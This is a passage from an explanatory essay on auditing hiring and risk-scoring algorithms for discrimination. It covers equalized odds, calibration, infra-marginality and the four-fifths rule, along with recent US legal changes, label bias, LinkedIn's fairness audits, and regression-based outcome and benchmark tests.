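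In the other example, the ranking is unfair and violates equalized odds, although Yu and Saint-Jacques state that it satisfies the criterion. The scores are correct for group O but reversed for group X, so someone in X with a qualification of q gets a score of 1 − q. The viewer invites each person with a probability equal to their true qualification. Suppose each group has equal numbers of people with qualifications of 0.2 and 0.8. In both groups, four-fifths of the people invited have a qualification of 0.8. These people score 0.8 in O and 0.2 in X, so the scores of invited people differ sharply between the groups. Equalized odds also fails for any other mix of qualifications, unless everyone has the same score.

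In the example, comparing average scores would not reveal the problem. Both groups average 0.5, even though the tool puts the worst candidates from group X at the top of the list.

An unfair rule can pass equalized odds, though, and a small change to the set-up is enough to produce one. Suppose 100 people apply from each group and the tool makes these decisions:

| Group | Applicants | Chance of success | Decision | Would succeed | Would fail |
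|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 32 | 50% | Hire | 16 | 16 |
| O | 68 | 6% | Reject | 4 | 64 |
| X | 68 | 94% | Hire | 64 | 4 |
| X | 32 | 50% | Reject | 16 | 16 |

The tool hires 80 percent of the people who would succeed in each group, 16 of 20 in group O and 64 of 80 in group X. It also hires 20 percent of those who would fail, 16 of 80 in O and 4 of 20 in X, so equalized odds holds exactly. Yet the tool hires an applicant with an even chance of success if they belong to O and rejects them if they belong to X. Yu and Saint-Jacques's broader point, that equalized odds can miss unfair treatment of equally qualified people, still holds even though their example fails.

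### Why calibration is different, and what it misses

Calibration by group compares people who have the same score, so it does not depend on how many people from each group have that score. In the table for the invented employer, 60 percent of those who score 0.6 would do well, whichever group they come from.

When calibration fails, a single cut-off can amount to a double standard, as it did with the faulty hiring score. COMPAS gives men and women with similar records the same score, but in the Broward data, women who scored seven reoffended less than half the time, while men who scored seven did so more than 60 percent of the time. Women at seven reoffended about as often as men at five. A judge who detained everyone at seven or above would therefore detain women at a lower risk than men.

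But calibration is also the same in the last column of the table, where the employer has openly lowered the threshold for group B. An auditor can use calibration to check what a score means, but not how the employer uses it. To rule out a double standard, the auditor also needs to know the threshold the employer applied to each group.

Calibrated scores can leave out information that would have helped one group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a hypothetical bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse nearly all black applicants who live in high-default areas, including those whose income and credit history would have qualified them.

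Infra-marginality also arises when a tool reports broad bands instead of exact scores. Suppose the invented employer's tool labels everyone at 0.6 or 0.8 "recommended". Among recommended applicants, 70 percent of A and 67 percent of B would do well, so the label looks miscalibrated even though the underlying scores are perfectly calibrated. With only two bands, checking calibration in the upper one is the same as comparing the two groups' success rates.

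### What American rules require

The selection-rate ratio has the most legal weight in American hiring. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, contain the *four-fifths rule*. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". A smaller gap can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The invented employer's ratio of 0.50 is well below the four-fifths threshold.

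New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, with ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio. If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median.

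For the invented employer, the median is 0.4, and 60 percent of A and 30 percent of B score above it, so the published ratio would be 0.50. If the employer interviewed only people at 0.8, it would select 30 percent of A and 10 percent of B, a ratio of 0.33. The published ratio would still be 0.50, because the median does not depend on the employer's threshold.

The four-fifths rule is part of a doctrine called *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on one group, even if nobody intended that. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate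 impact from its civil-rights rules for recipients of federal money. The Federal Trade Commission has since given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations.

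The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines. In July, the National Law Review reported that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan had gone to the White House for review by October. On the projected timetable, the four-fifths rule remains in force until at least January 2027.

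Employers would be unwise to treat the matter as settled. The opinion does not bind the courts, and rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, which has not changed. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. Illinois and California also have their own disparate-impact laws.

### The ratio as a legal screen

A selection-rate ratio cannot detect a double standard, but Title VII does not require it to. The Office of Legal Counsel describes three steps in a disparate-impact case. First, the complainant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. The ratio matters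 at the first step, and differences in qualification matter at the second.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine on these grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows takes the legal question about any screening device to be "does it actually measure what the job requires?" In *Griggs*, the company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. An auditor looking for separate written requirements would have found none, because the same ones applied to everybody. But they excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The disparity gave the court a reason to examine that relationship.

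The hypothetical employer should pass the same inquiry. Its ratio is only 0.50, but it can show that its scores predict performance, and no alternative could predict it better. The employer would have spent some time and paid lawyers' fees because of the screen, but the screen would not have ruled out its tool.

An employer may, however, prefer to avoid the questions. This one could raise its ratio to exactly 0.80 by also hiring 18 of the 30 applicants from B who scored 0.4, while still rejecting everyone from A with that score. It would then pass the four-fifths rule by creating a double standard. The Office of Legal Counsel makes this its main objection and cites New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination. Employers are more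 tempted to avoid the questions when a defence is expensive, and the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study linking test scores to job performance.

The Office's remedy is to make the second step easy by presuming that aptitude tests and similar procedures are job-related, and by letting an employer justify a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. That would reduce the pressure to adjust the numbers, but it would also remove much of the reason for having a screen, because an employer with a plausible-sounding tool would no longer need to find out whether it worked.

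The reply is much weaker for Local Law 144, which requires the ratio but not the later steps. The law's audits need not include evidence that scores predict performance. A job applicant who reads a published ratio of 0.50 cannot tell whether the tool underrates one group or accurately reflects a difference in the people who applied.

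## Choosing a fairness standard and an outcome to measure

Before testing anything, an auditor has to decide what rule the employer should have followed and what counts as a good hire. An employer can pass under one answer and fail under another, even with the same records. The rule used so far, a single threshold on qualification, has a good argument in its favor but also faces some serious objections.

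### The case for one threshold

Suppose an employer gains $20,000 from a hire who does well and loses $30,000 on one who does badly. Hiring someone with qualification q then brings an expected

20,000q − 30,000(1 − q)

which is positive when q is above 30,000 / 50,000, or 0.6. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* derives the general rule. If b is the gain from a success and c the loss from a failure, the best threshold is c / (b + c). Group membership does not appear in it. An employer who demands 0.8 from one group turns away people at 0.7, each worth an expected $5,000, and an employer who accepts 0.5 from another group loses an expected $5,000 on each hire at that level. A single threshold also means that equally promising applicants get the same answer, which is most of its moral appeal.

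The derivation assumes that b and c are the same for everyone, that the employer is indifferent to risk, that there are enough places for everyone who qualifies, and that one decision does not affect the value of another. Corbett-Davies and Goel give cases where these assumptions fail. Jailing a single parent before trial may do more harm than jailing someone without children, which could justify a different threshold. A mixed student body may benefit all of a university's students. They also cite a theoretical model by Hu and Chen in which group-specific hiring thresholds encourage members of an under-represented group to invest in training, until the separate thresholds are no longer needed.

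The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* contrasts diabetes screening, where most people agree on what a good policy would achieve, with college admissions, where they disagree about how to balance academic preparation against diversity. It recommends arguing about such trade-offs openly instead of imposing a mathematical definition of fairness. An auditor can accept this and still test for a double standard. The test shows whether the thresholds differ, and an employer who set different thresholds on purpose can then be asked to justify them.

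### When earlier discrimination shapes qualification

Imagine 100 people from each of groups A and B, all equally able, looking for their first job. A prejudiced employer hires 60 from A and 30 from B. A year's experience raises a person's chance of doing well in the next job from 50 to 70 percent. A second employer hires everyone whose chance is at least 60 percent, so it takes the 60 people from A and 30 from B who have experience, and 70 percent of each group's hires succeed. A test for a double standard should find nothing wrong with the second employer, because it holds both groups to the same standard, even though the whole difference in its hiring comes from the first employer's discrimination.

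*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) defines three kinds of discrimination that apply here. *Direct discrimination* is treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision maker sees is the same. *Systemic discrimination* is the difference in treatment that arises because direct discrimination elsewhere has changed what the decision maker sees, or how productive people are. *Total discrimination* combines the two, and is the difference in treatment between equally qualified members of the two groups. The researcher has to choose what "equally qualified" means. Total discrimination at the second employer is zero if it means having the same CV when applying there, and 30 percentage points if it means having the same ability on entering the labour market.

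Their hypothetical medical example shows how much can depend on this choice. A nurse records each patient's history, and a doctor then decides whether to recommend cancer screening. Three economists study this process and reach different results, each correct for the question asked. The first gives doctors identical files and finds that they slightly favour black patients. The second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds a slight advantage for white patients, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same underlying cancer status and finds a large advantage for white patients, because black patients less often know their family history.

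Bohren and colleagues also measured systemic discrimination in real hiring by sending fictitious applications to American automotive firms. Among applicants with no work experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was 4 points. Experience raised callbacks by 10 points, so missing out on a first job makes it harder to get a second. The researchers combined these results with the number of local vacancies and a survey of how often callbacks lead to jobs, and estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic. The estimate depends on the vacancy and survey data because a fictitious applicant can't take a job and gain experience.

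Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) describe another experiment, on hiring in science and technology, in which a language model wrote recommendation letters for CVs with male or female names. Hiring managers offered applicants with men's names and men's letters a wage 21 percent higher than applicants with women's names and women's letters. When the women had letters written for men, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. An audit that compared applicants with identical letters would therefore have missed nearly all of the original gap. Because a machine wrote the letters, the experiment measures the effect of such wording but not how often human referees write that way, although earlier research has found similar differences in real letters.

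In reply to the general objection, Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in risk. But they argue that this does not make an estimate of someone's present risk inaccurate, and that it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for estimating risk correctly. This seems right about the second employer, who has wronged nobody by the usual standard, but it doesn't help a city find out why members of group B have fewer jobs. The wider definition is better for that purpose, and it can also help the city decide where to intervene, which in the example is at the first employer.

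The single-threshold standard does cover some systemic discrimination. Suppose the year of experience taught people nothing and served only as evidence of ability. A lack of experience would then be a worse sign in group A than in group B, whose members often lacked it because of prejudice. An employer who read both CVs alike would underestimate B's applicants, and a single cut-off on those estimates could amount to a double standard. A well-informed employer could correct for this, but Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) found in an earlier draft that hiring managers did not. The researchers told managers about a 2003 study in which black applicants had lost out on entry-level jobs, and explained that the CVs reflected its results. The managers still rated the CVs with black names, which had thinner work histories as a result, about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Almost all of that gap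 came from the work histories rather than the names.

If "equally qualified" means that two people would perform equally well, measuring total discrimination means comparing error rates. The hypothetical employer in the previous section rejected 22 percent of the good workers in group A and 50 percent of those in group B. Those figures cannot establish that the employer applied a double standard, but they show that the process as a whole, including the evidence available to the employer, served good workers in group B much worse.

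### Group membership as evidence

Another objection is that accurate statistical discrimination passes the test. Suppose that among applicants with a particular CV, 64 percent of group A and 56 percent of group B would do well, for reasons the CV doesn't show. An employer with a threshold of 60 percent who takes group membership into account hires only the A applicants with this CV. The employer passes because Gaebler and Goel include group membership in the information that determines qualification.

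Now suppose a second employer ignores group membership, as a law or company policy may require. If the two groups are equally common at every CV, this employer estimates 60 percent for everyone with the CV in question and hires them all. Measured by true qualification rates, its thresholds are 64 percent for A and 56 percent for B, so it fails the audit, even though the first employer passed while using group membership.

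When group membership predicts performance, an employer generally cannot both ignore it and apply one threshold to the best available estimate. There are reasonable arguments for using group membership. The COMPAS scores described earlier overstated women's risk because they ignored sex. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its supreme court approved this in 2016, reasoning that accuracy benefits defendants too. Including group membership can also correct for biased records. If police arrest black drug sellers more often than white ones for the same number of sales, past arrests exaggerate black defendants' risk, and a model that includes race can give those arrests less weight.

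But the B applicant with the 56 percent estimate may be an excellent worker who loses the job because of what other members of the group have done. Many people think an employer should not be allowed to reason that way even when the statistics are correct. An auditor enforcing that principle should test whether identical files get identical answers, for instance by sending fictitious applications.

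### Redlining

A decision maker can also discriminate by deliberately ignoring relevant information. *Redlining* is the practice, once common among American mortgage lenders and now illegal, of judging applicants by their neighbourhood, much as the bank with the postcode scores did. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Credit histories distinguish strong applicants, who have a 95 percent chance, from weak ones, who have a 55 percent chance. In the North district 80 percent of applicants are strong, and in the South 40 percent are, with no difference between black and white applicants within a district. The bank ignores credit histories and assigns every applicant the average chance for their district, which is 87 percent in the North and 71 percent in the South. It therefore approves everyone in the North and nobody in the South.

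| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Living in the North | 80 | 20 |
| Living in the South | 20 | 80 |
| Strong applicants, both districts | 72 | 48 |
| Approved | 80 | 20 |
| Strong applicants refused | 8 | 32 |
| Repayment rate among those approved | 87% | 87% |

The bank applied one threshold to its estimates, which are calibrated. Approved borrowers repay equally often in both groups, and because they all had the same estimate, comparing marginal borrowers shows no gap either. Yet the bank refused two-thirds of the strong black applicants and one-ninth of the strong white ones. It made 100 loans and can expect 13 defaults, whereas by reading the credit histories it could have made 120 loans and expected 6. Corbett-Davies and Goel class the strategy as taste-based discrimination because it sacrifices profit.

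Whether an audit can catch this bank depends on the definition of qualification. The bank passes if qualification means the probability of repayment given the information the bank used. Here, qualification has meant the probability given everything the bank could know. By that definition, the bank followed no threshold, because it refused people with a 95 percent chance of repaying while approving others with a 55 percent chance. An auditor who obtains the credit histories can see the problem even among approved borrowers, because those histories separate people who repay 95 percent of the time from those who repay 55 percent of the time.

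It is harder to say how much a decision maker ought to find out. A bank ought to use a credit history already in its files, but gathering further records takes time and money and may improve the estimates very little. The designers of a scoring model may also leave out a useful predictor without intending to discriminate. Coarse estimates can favour a group as well as harm it. If the average white defendant is low-risk, a court could give every white defendant the group's average score and detain none of them, while judging black defendants individually.

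### Another use of the word

In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) use "infra-marginality" differently, to mean a harm done to individuals by departing from a single threshold. They focus on rules that force equal results between groups. For example, a classifier adjusted to equalize results by race may treat women of the advantaged race worse than their own risk warrants.

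Their measure is

η = E[ |C(x) − f(x)| ]

where C(x) is the decision a person actually gets, 1 or 0, and f(x) is the decision they would get under a single threshold on their true probability. So η is the share of people who get the wrong answer by the single-threshold standard. When the hypothetical employer in the previous section lowered the threshold for group B alone, the decision changed for 30 of 200 applicants, giving an η of 0.15.

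Biswas and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated data and on two standard datasets, about incomes and medical expenses, and found that putting more weight on group parity raised η. For the real data, they had to use a model's estimates in place of the true probabilities. They also proved that accurate classifiers have a low η, but only to within a margin equal to the error rate of the ideal single-threshold rule. For the hypothetical employer, that margin is 30 percentage points, because many outcomes remain uncertain even when everyone's probability is known perfectly. The employer's error rate with the lowered threshold is 33 percent, so the theorem shows only that η is between 3 and 63 percent. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a low η when success is hard to predict, as it usually is in hiring.

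An employer with one threshold for everybody has no infra-marginality in this sense. The rest of this discussion uses the term as economists do, to mean a difficulty in measuring discrimination, which an auditor can still face in full when examining that employer.

### Biased performance ratings

Every outcome test relies on a record of who did well. In hiring, that record is often a manager's rating, and the manager may be biased too. Suppose managers' ratings understate group B's success rate by five percentage points. The next table compares only marginal hires, whose true success rate equals the threshold they faced, so that the effect of biased ratings is kept separate from infra-marginality.

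| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Rated successful, A | Rated successful, B | What the auditor infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 55% | B faced a lower threshold |
| 60% | 65% | 60% | 60% | Equal thresholds |
| 60% | 63% | 60% | 58% | B faced a lower threshold |

In the first row, the ratings lead the auditor to see a double standard that doesn't exist, and in the second, the auditor misses a real one. In the third, members of B had to be better than members of A to get the job, but the auditor concludes that the employer held them to a lower standard. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in the error.

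The second row shows what to expect when an employer trains a hiring tool on its own managers' ratings. The tool learns that people in B with a true qualification of 65 percent get good ratings 60 percent of the time, and scores them at 60. With a single cut-off on the score, people in B then need a true qualification five points higher than people in the other group. An auditor who checks the tool against the same ratings will find that the scores match them. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this error *label bias* and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

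The usual remedy is to choose an outcome that depends less on judgement. Biswas and colleagues suggest whether a search found a weapon or whether a patient recovered, and warn against success at school or work. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider loan default equally sound because it is what the lender wants to predict. The mortgage dispute is a reason for some caution about default, since a lender can give some borrowers more time to catch up than others. An apparently objective figure at work, such as sales, can have the same defect, because sales depend partly on which customers the manager assigned.

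A second source can help check the record. Researchers have compared the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes with the mix in victims' reports and in surveys where people admit to offences, and found them similar. An employer could have someone who doesn't know the workers regrade a sample of their work. If no second source is available, an auditor can at least report how large a rating bias would overturn the result. If the ratings of marginal hires from the two groups differ by three points, a bias of three points would be enough to explain the gap.

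### Missing outcomes and other aims

An auditor who wants to calculate error rates needs outcomes for rejected applicants. Estimates based on the records of hired applicants are unreliable, because people hired despite a weak CV may have impressed the interviewer in a way that rejected applicants with similar CVs did not.

Biswas and colleagues suggest making some decisions at random, which would reveal how people below the threshold perform. This costs a website little but is expensive for an employer. With the gains and losses assumed earlier, 50 trial hires at a qualification of 0.5 would cost an expected $250,000. In bail cases, researchers can follow released defendants and wait until detained ones get out. ProPublica's reporters used each defendant's first two years out of jail. But time in jail may make someone more likely to reoffend, so what detained defendants do after jail may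 not quite match what they would have done if the judge had released them.

Outcomes can also go missing after selection. Suppose an employer hires 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, and 60 in each group do well. If ten of B's unsuccessful hires leave before their first review, B's recorded success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67 percent, compared with 60 percent for A. An outcome test would then suggest that B faced a higher threshold. The auditor should therefore count the hires with no rating before comparing those who have one.

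A perfectly recorded outcome can still be the wrong one to measure if the employer was aiming at something else. Suppose the employer requires a 60 percent chance that a hire will both perform well and stay two years. Marginal hires from A have an 80 percent chance of performing well, and 75 percent of those good performers stay. For B the figures are 75 and 80 percent. Marginal hires from both groups therefore have a 60 percent chance of doing both, so the threshold is the same. An auditor who could not observe the employer's interest in retention, and looked only at performance, would see 80 percent for A and 75 percent for B and wrongly infer a stricter standard for A, even though the test was confined to marginal candidates.

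The auditor doesn't have to accept whatever aim the employer states. If members of B tend to leave because their managers treat them badly, a tool that selects applicants who are likely to stay will disadvantage later applicants from B because of that treatment. The auditor should test the employer against its actual aim and separately ask whether that aim is defensible.

### The algorithm's bias and the recruiter's

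On an online job platform, the outcome is often another person's decision. LinkedIn's InstaJob algorithm notifies members about newly posted jobs. In the version that Yu and Saint-Jacques audited, a notification counted as a full success if the member applied and a recruiter took an interest, and as a partial success if the member applied but no recruiter took an interest. The algorithm predicted this outcome for each member and job and sent a notification when the prediction exceeded a common threshold.

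Yu and Saint-Jacques define the algorithm's bias relative to that objective. The algorithm is biased against a group if it underestimates the group's outcomes compared with another's, so that better-qualified people miss out on notifications. Human bias lies in how people act on the choices they are given. Women may hold back from applying for jobs that similarly qualified men would try for, and recruiters may prefer one group's applications. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Engineers can correct a score that underestimates a group, but that won't change a recruiter's preferences. Yu and Saint-Jacques suggest addressing human bias through changes to the site, such as showing experience more prominently than names and photographs, or telling hesitant members that they rank in the top 10 percent of applicants.

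But the separation also lets human bias into the definition of qualification. Suppose a man and a woman would do a job equally well and both would apply if notified. Recruiters respond to 20 percent of applications from men like him and 15 percent from women like her. An algorithm that counts only recruiters' responses, and predicts them perfectly, scores him at 0.20 and her at 0.15. With a threshold of 0.18, only he hears about the job. The algorithm has made no error and passes the audit. In Bohren and colleagues' terms, the recruiters' direct discrimination has become systemic discrimination in who gets notified.

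The actual audit found that men had better outcomes than women with similar scores, so by this definition the algorithm was biased against men, and correcting it would have moved notifications from women to men. That correction may have been entirely fair. But if recruiters favoured men, part of it would have made the algorithm follow their preference more closely. The audit cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measures qualification by recruiters' responses.

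Yu and Saint-Jacques acknowledge that they take the objective as given and examine the algorithm at one moment. They leave aside what happens when a platform retrains an algorithm on the results of its own recommendations. In the example, the woman never learns of the job, so no recruiter can respond to her, and the next version of the algorithm has less evidence about women like her. An algorithm trained to predict job performance would give the two candidates the same score if their managers rated them fairly.

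## Testing with scores or individual records

When software selects applicants by score, an auditor can identify those who were barely accepted, which personnel records rarely show. If a tool accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or above, for example, the auditor can look at the people who scored 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62. Provided the score alone decided, these are the marginal candidates, and their outcomes reveal the threshold applied to their group, which the group's average does not. An auditor without scores may be able to build a substitute from the applicants' files, though this is harder.

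### Just above the cut-off

The test that Yu and Saint-Jacques designed for LinkedIn starts with the selected candidates whose scores lie in a narrow band above the cut-off. Within the band, the auditor fits the regression

outcome = α + β × (1 for members of X, 0 for members of O) + γ × score

and checks whether β differs from zero by more than chance would explain. β is the gap in outcomes between members of the two groups who have the same score. If members of O at the cut-off succeed 60 percent of the time and members of X 65 percent, β is five points. The tool underrates X, and the shared cut-off holds X's members to a threshold five points higher. The band extends only upwards, because nobody knows how the candidates below the cut-off would have done.

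The score term corrects for a small infra-marginality problem within the band. Suppose the score is accurate and the band runs from 0.60 to 0.70. If O's members are spread evenly across the band while X's become steadily fewer towards the top, 65 percent of O's members will succeed, compared with about 63 percent of X's. Controlling for the score removes this gap, as long as the success rate rises roughly linearly with the score.

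Controlling for the score can hide discrimination if the groups faced different cut-offs. Suppose an employer with an accurate score accepts members of O at 0.5 but members of X only at 0.7. People with equal scores would still do equally well, so β would be close to zero and the auditor would miss the double standard. In that case, the auditor should drop the score term and compare candidates just above their own group's cut-off. So the auditor has to find out how the employer turns scores into decisions before running any regression.

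How to interpret a gap in outcomes between groups also depends on whether the score alone decides who is selected. If a recruiter reads the files of everyone above the cut-off and hires a third of them, outcomes exist only for the people hired. The gap may then come from the recruiter's choices and not from the score.

### How many people the test needs

A narrow band keeps the comparison close to the cut-off but contains few people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of five points around a success rate of 60 percent, an auditor needs

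n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 1,500

people from each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance of detection.

All 1,500 people from each group must be inside the band. If the band is the lowest-scoring tenth of the people selected, the tool must have selected about 15,000 from each group. Detecting a ten-point gap would take a quarter as many people, and detecting a 2.5-point gap would take four times as many. A firm that hires 200 people a year from each group would have only 20 of each in the band. The test would be unlikely to detect a gap smaller than about 43 points, so a finding of "no significant difference" from such a firm means almost nothing. Widening the band brings in more people, but the auditor then relies more on the score term to make them comparable.

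### Rankings

An error in a score far above the cut-off doesn't change the decision. A tool that gives 0.95 to someone who deserves 0.85 accepts that person either way, so an auditor testing a cut-off can disregard the error. In a ranked list, though, an error at any score can matter, because a slightly higher score can move a candidate up a place, and the people near the bottom may never be seen.

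For a ranking, the auditor repeats the regression at each score level that both groups reach, which tests calibration by group. In practice, the auditor divides the scores into bands, such as tenths, and tests each band. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one, so a gap in the same direction at most score levels is much better evidence than a single significant result.

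Pooling candidates from many lists also requires a score to mean the same thing in each list. Some algorithms produce scores that only rank candidates within a single search, so a 0.7 in one list can't be compared with a 0.7 in another. Yu and Saint-Jacques developed a separate test for these algorithms with Jonathan Roth in 2021.

### Two audits at LinkedIn

Yu and Saint-Jacques worked at LinkedIn when they applied these tests to old versions of two of its algorithms. They compared men, women, and members whose gender the company did not know. LinkedIn had too little data to compare other groups.

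For the job-notification algorithm, the band was the lowest tenth of scores among the notified members. The gap in men's favour mentioned earlier appeared both there and at higher scores. To judge how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a correction. They used the fitted regressions to predict everyone's outcome, accounting for the gender gap, and then gave each job's notifications to the members with the highest predictions, keeping the number per job the same. Women received fewer notifications, the other two categories received more, and the total outcome rose by almost 1 percent.

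The rise is small partly because the members who swapped places were all near the cut-off, where a notification was least likely to lead to anything. The rise is also a prediction, since LinkedIn did not send the reallocated notifications as part of the audit. The calculation assumes that the gender gap just above the cut-off also held below it, among members whose response to a notification nobody had observed.

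The second audit covered People You May Know, the connection-ranking feature mentioned earlier, and found the opposite error. Women had better outcomes than men with the same scores, so the algorithm underrated women. The researchers then re-ranked the candidates using corrected scores, which should have moved women up the list. The paper reports that men moved up while women and members of unknown gender moved down, and calls this consistent with the algorithm having underrated the latter two groups. That contradicts the finding about women's outcomes. The paper states that finding several times and the direction of the re-ranking only once, so the mistake is probably in the description of the re-ranking. The direction is easy to reverse because a larger rank number means a lower place.

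Because of the company's privacy rules, the paper omits most of the figures a reader would need to judge how large the errors were. These include the scale of the outcome graphs, the number of notifications that were reallocated, the changes in average rank and the exact formula for a successful connection. The paper also does not give the number of members in either audit. The only indication of size in the text is the rise of almost 1 percent. So the audits establish that two algorithms at one company erred in opposite directions, but not whether the errors were large enough for a member to notice. According to the paper, LinkedIn had built bias detection and correction into all its AI systems by 2022.

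### When candidates respond to the cut-off

The cut-off test takes candidates' qualifications as given. In *Outcome Tests for Policies*, Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) consider a decision maker who announces a rule in advance, and people who can then change how qualified they are. Such a rule can be a written policy or an algorithm.

In a hypothetical case, an employer publishes the pass mark for an entrance exam a year ahead. People who train for the job will do it well, and people who don't will do it badly. As in the earlier calculation, a good hire earns the employer $20,000 and a bad one costs it $30,000, so the employer breaks even on average when an applicant has a 60 percent chance of doing the job well.

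Suppose the marginal applicants from group A succeed 65 percent of the time. Raising A's pass mark by one point would exclude 50 of them, each worth an expected $2,500, at a cost of $125,000. But the higher mark would also persuade six more members of A to train. If trained people pass the exam 80 percent of the time and untrained people 20 percent, each person who decides to train is worth

0.8 × $20,000 + 0.2 × $30,000 = $22,000

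because the employer gains a probable good hire and avoids a possible bad one. Six of them are worth $132,000, so the employer raises the mark. In group B, nobody's decision to train depends on the pass mark, and the employer leaves it where marginal applicants succeed 60 percent of the time. The cut-off test finds a gap of more than five points, although the employer values a good worker from A exactly as much as one from B.

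In general, the best pass mark for a group satisfies

m × [bq − c(1 − q)] = r × V

where b and c are the gain from a good hire and the loss from a bad one, m is the number of applicants a slightly higher mark would exclude, q is their success rate, r is the number of extra people it would induce to train, and V is what each of those is worth to the employer. When r is zero, q equals c / (b + c), the single threshold derived earlier. When r differs between groups, q will usually differ as well. It can even be negative, if a higher mark discourages people from trying.

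The corrected test checks this whole condition for each group. To run it, an auditor needs an estimate of r, perhaps from similar employers with slightly different pass marks. The auditor also needs both groups' false positive and false negative rates, which the ordinary test does not require. Lee and colleagues offer theory but no data, and they acknowledge that r would be difficult to estimate.

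Whether the example reveals a flaw in the ordinary test depends on what the auditor wants to know. The employer rejects people from A whose chance of success is 62 percent and hires people from B whose chance is 60 percent. The test correctly detects this double standard, but it would be a mistake to infer prejudice from it. Even without prejudice, an American employer could not defend the practice, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

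The ordinary test also still works if the decision maker judges each case as it arises, or if people cannot respond to the rule. The problem seems more likely to arise with a published exam cut-off than with LinkedIn's notifications, because LinkedIn members had no obvious way of knowing where the cut-off was.

### Too few controls and too many

An auditor who has applicants' files but no scores has to use the benchmark test, which lacks some of the relevant information. Controlling for everything in the files, in what researchers call a kitchen-sink regression, is meant to prevent omitted-variable bias, but it can create the opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named *included-variable bias*. Controlling for something that has little to do with qualification can hide a disparity that arises through it.

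The standard illustration is *Griggs*, in which a power company required a diploma for jobs that did not need one. *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, gives a simple version in which a company promotes only people with diplomas and is more likely to promote those with more experience. Suppose 70 percent of white employees and 30 percent of black employees have a diploma, and experience is the same in both groups. If half of those with diplomas are promoted, the promotion rates are 35 percent for white employees and 15 percent for black employees. An auditor who controls only for experience finds this 20-point gap. An auditor who also controls for the diploma finds no gap, because black and white employees with diplomas and equal experience are promoted at the same rate. The second regression correctly shows that race played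 no direct part, but it leaves out the effect of the diploma requirement, which is the kind of rule the court struck down in *Griggs*.

Leaving out every suspect variable does not solve the problem, because a postcode can stand in for race and still help predict whether a borrower will repay. Ayres suggested keeping such variables and capping their influence at a justifiable level, but gave no practical way to set that level.

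### Comparing decisions at equal estimates

In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) use outcomes to determine how much each variable should count, a method they call *risk-adjusted regression*. In a hiring audit, the auditor first fits a model to the people the employer hired, predicting success from everything in their files, including group membership. The auditor then uses the model to estimate the qualification of every applicant, hired or not.

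In the second step, the auditor asks whether applicants with equal estimates had equal chances of being hired, using a regression of the form

log-odds of being hired = group effect + g(estimated qualification)

where g is a curve that the auditor fits to the data. The third step is to check how wrong the estimates would have to be to overturn the result.

This is still a benchmark test, but it has a single control. Each characteristic counts only to the extent that it predicts success, so a postcode may count, but a diploma that doesn't predict success does not. Because the auditor compares decisions about equally qualified people, differences in the groups' overall distributions of qualification don't produce a gap by themselves.

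An employer may have legitimate aims besides the measured outcome, and the auditor can add controls for them. But each added control could reintroduce included-variable bias.
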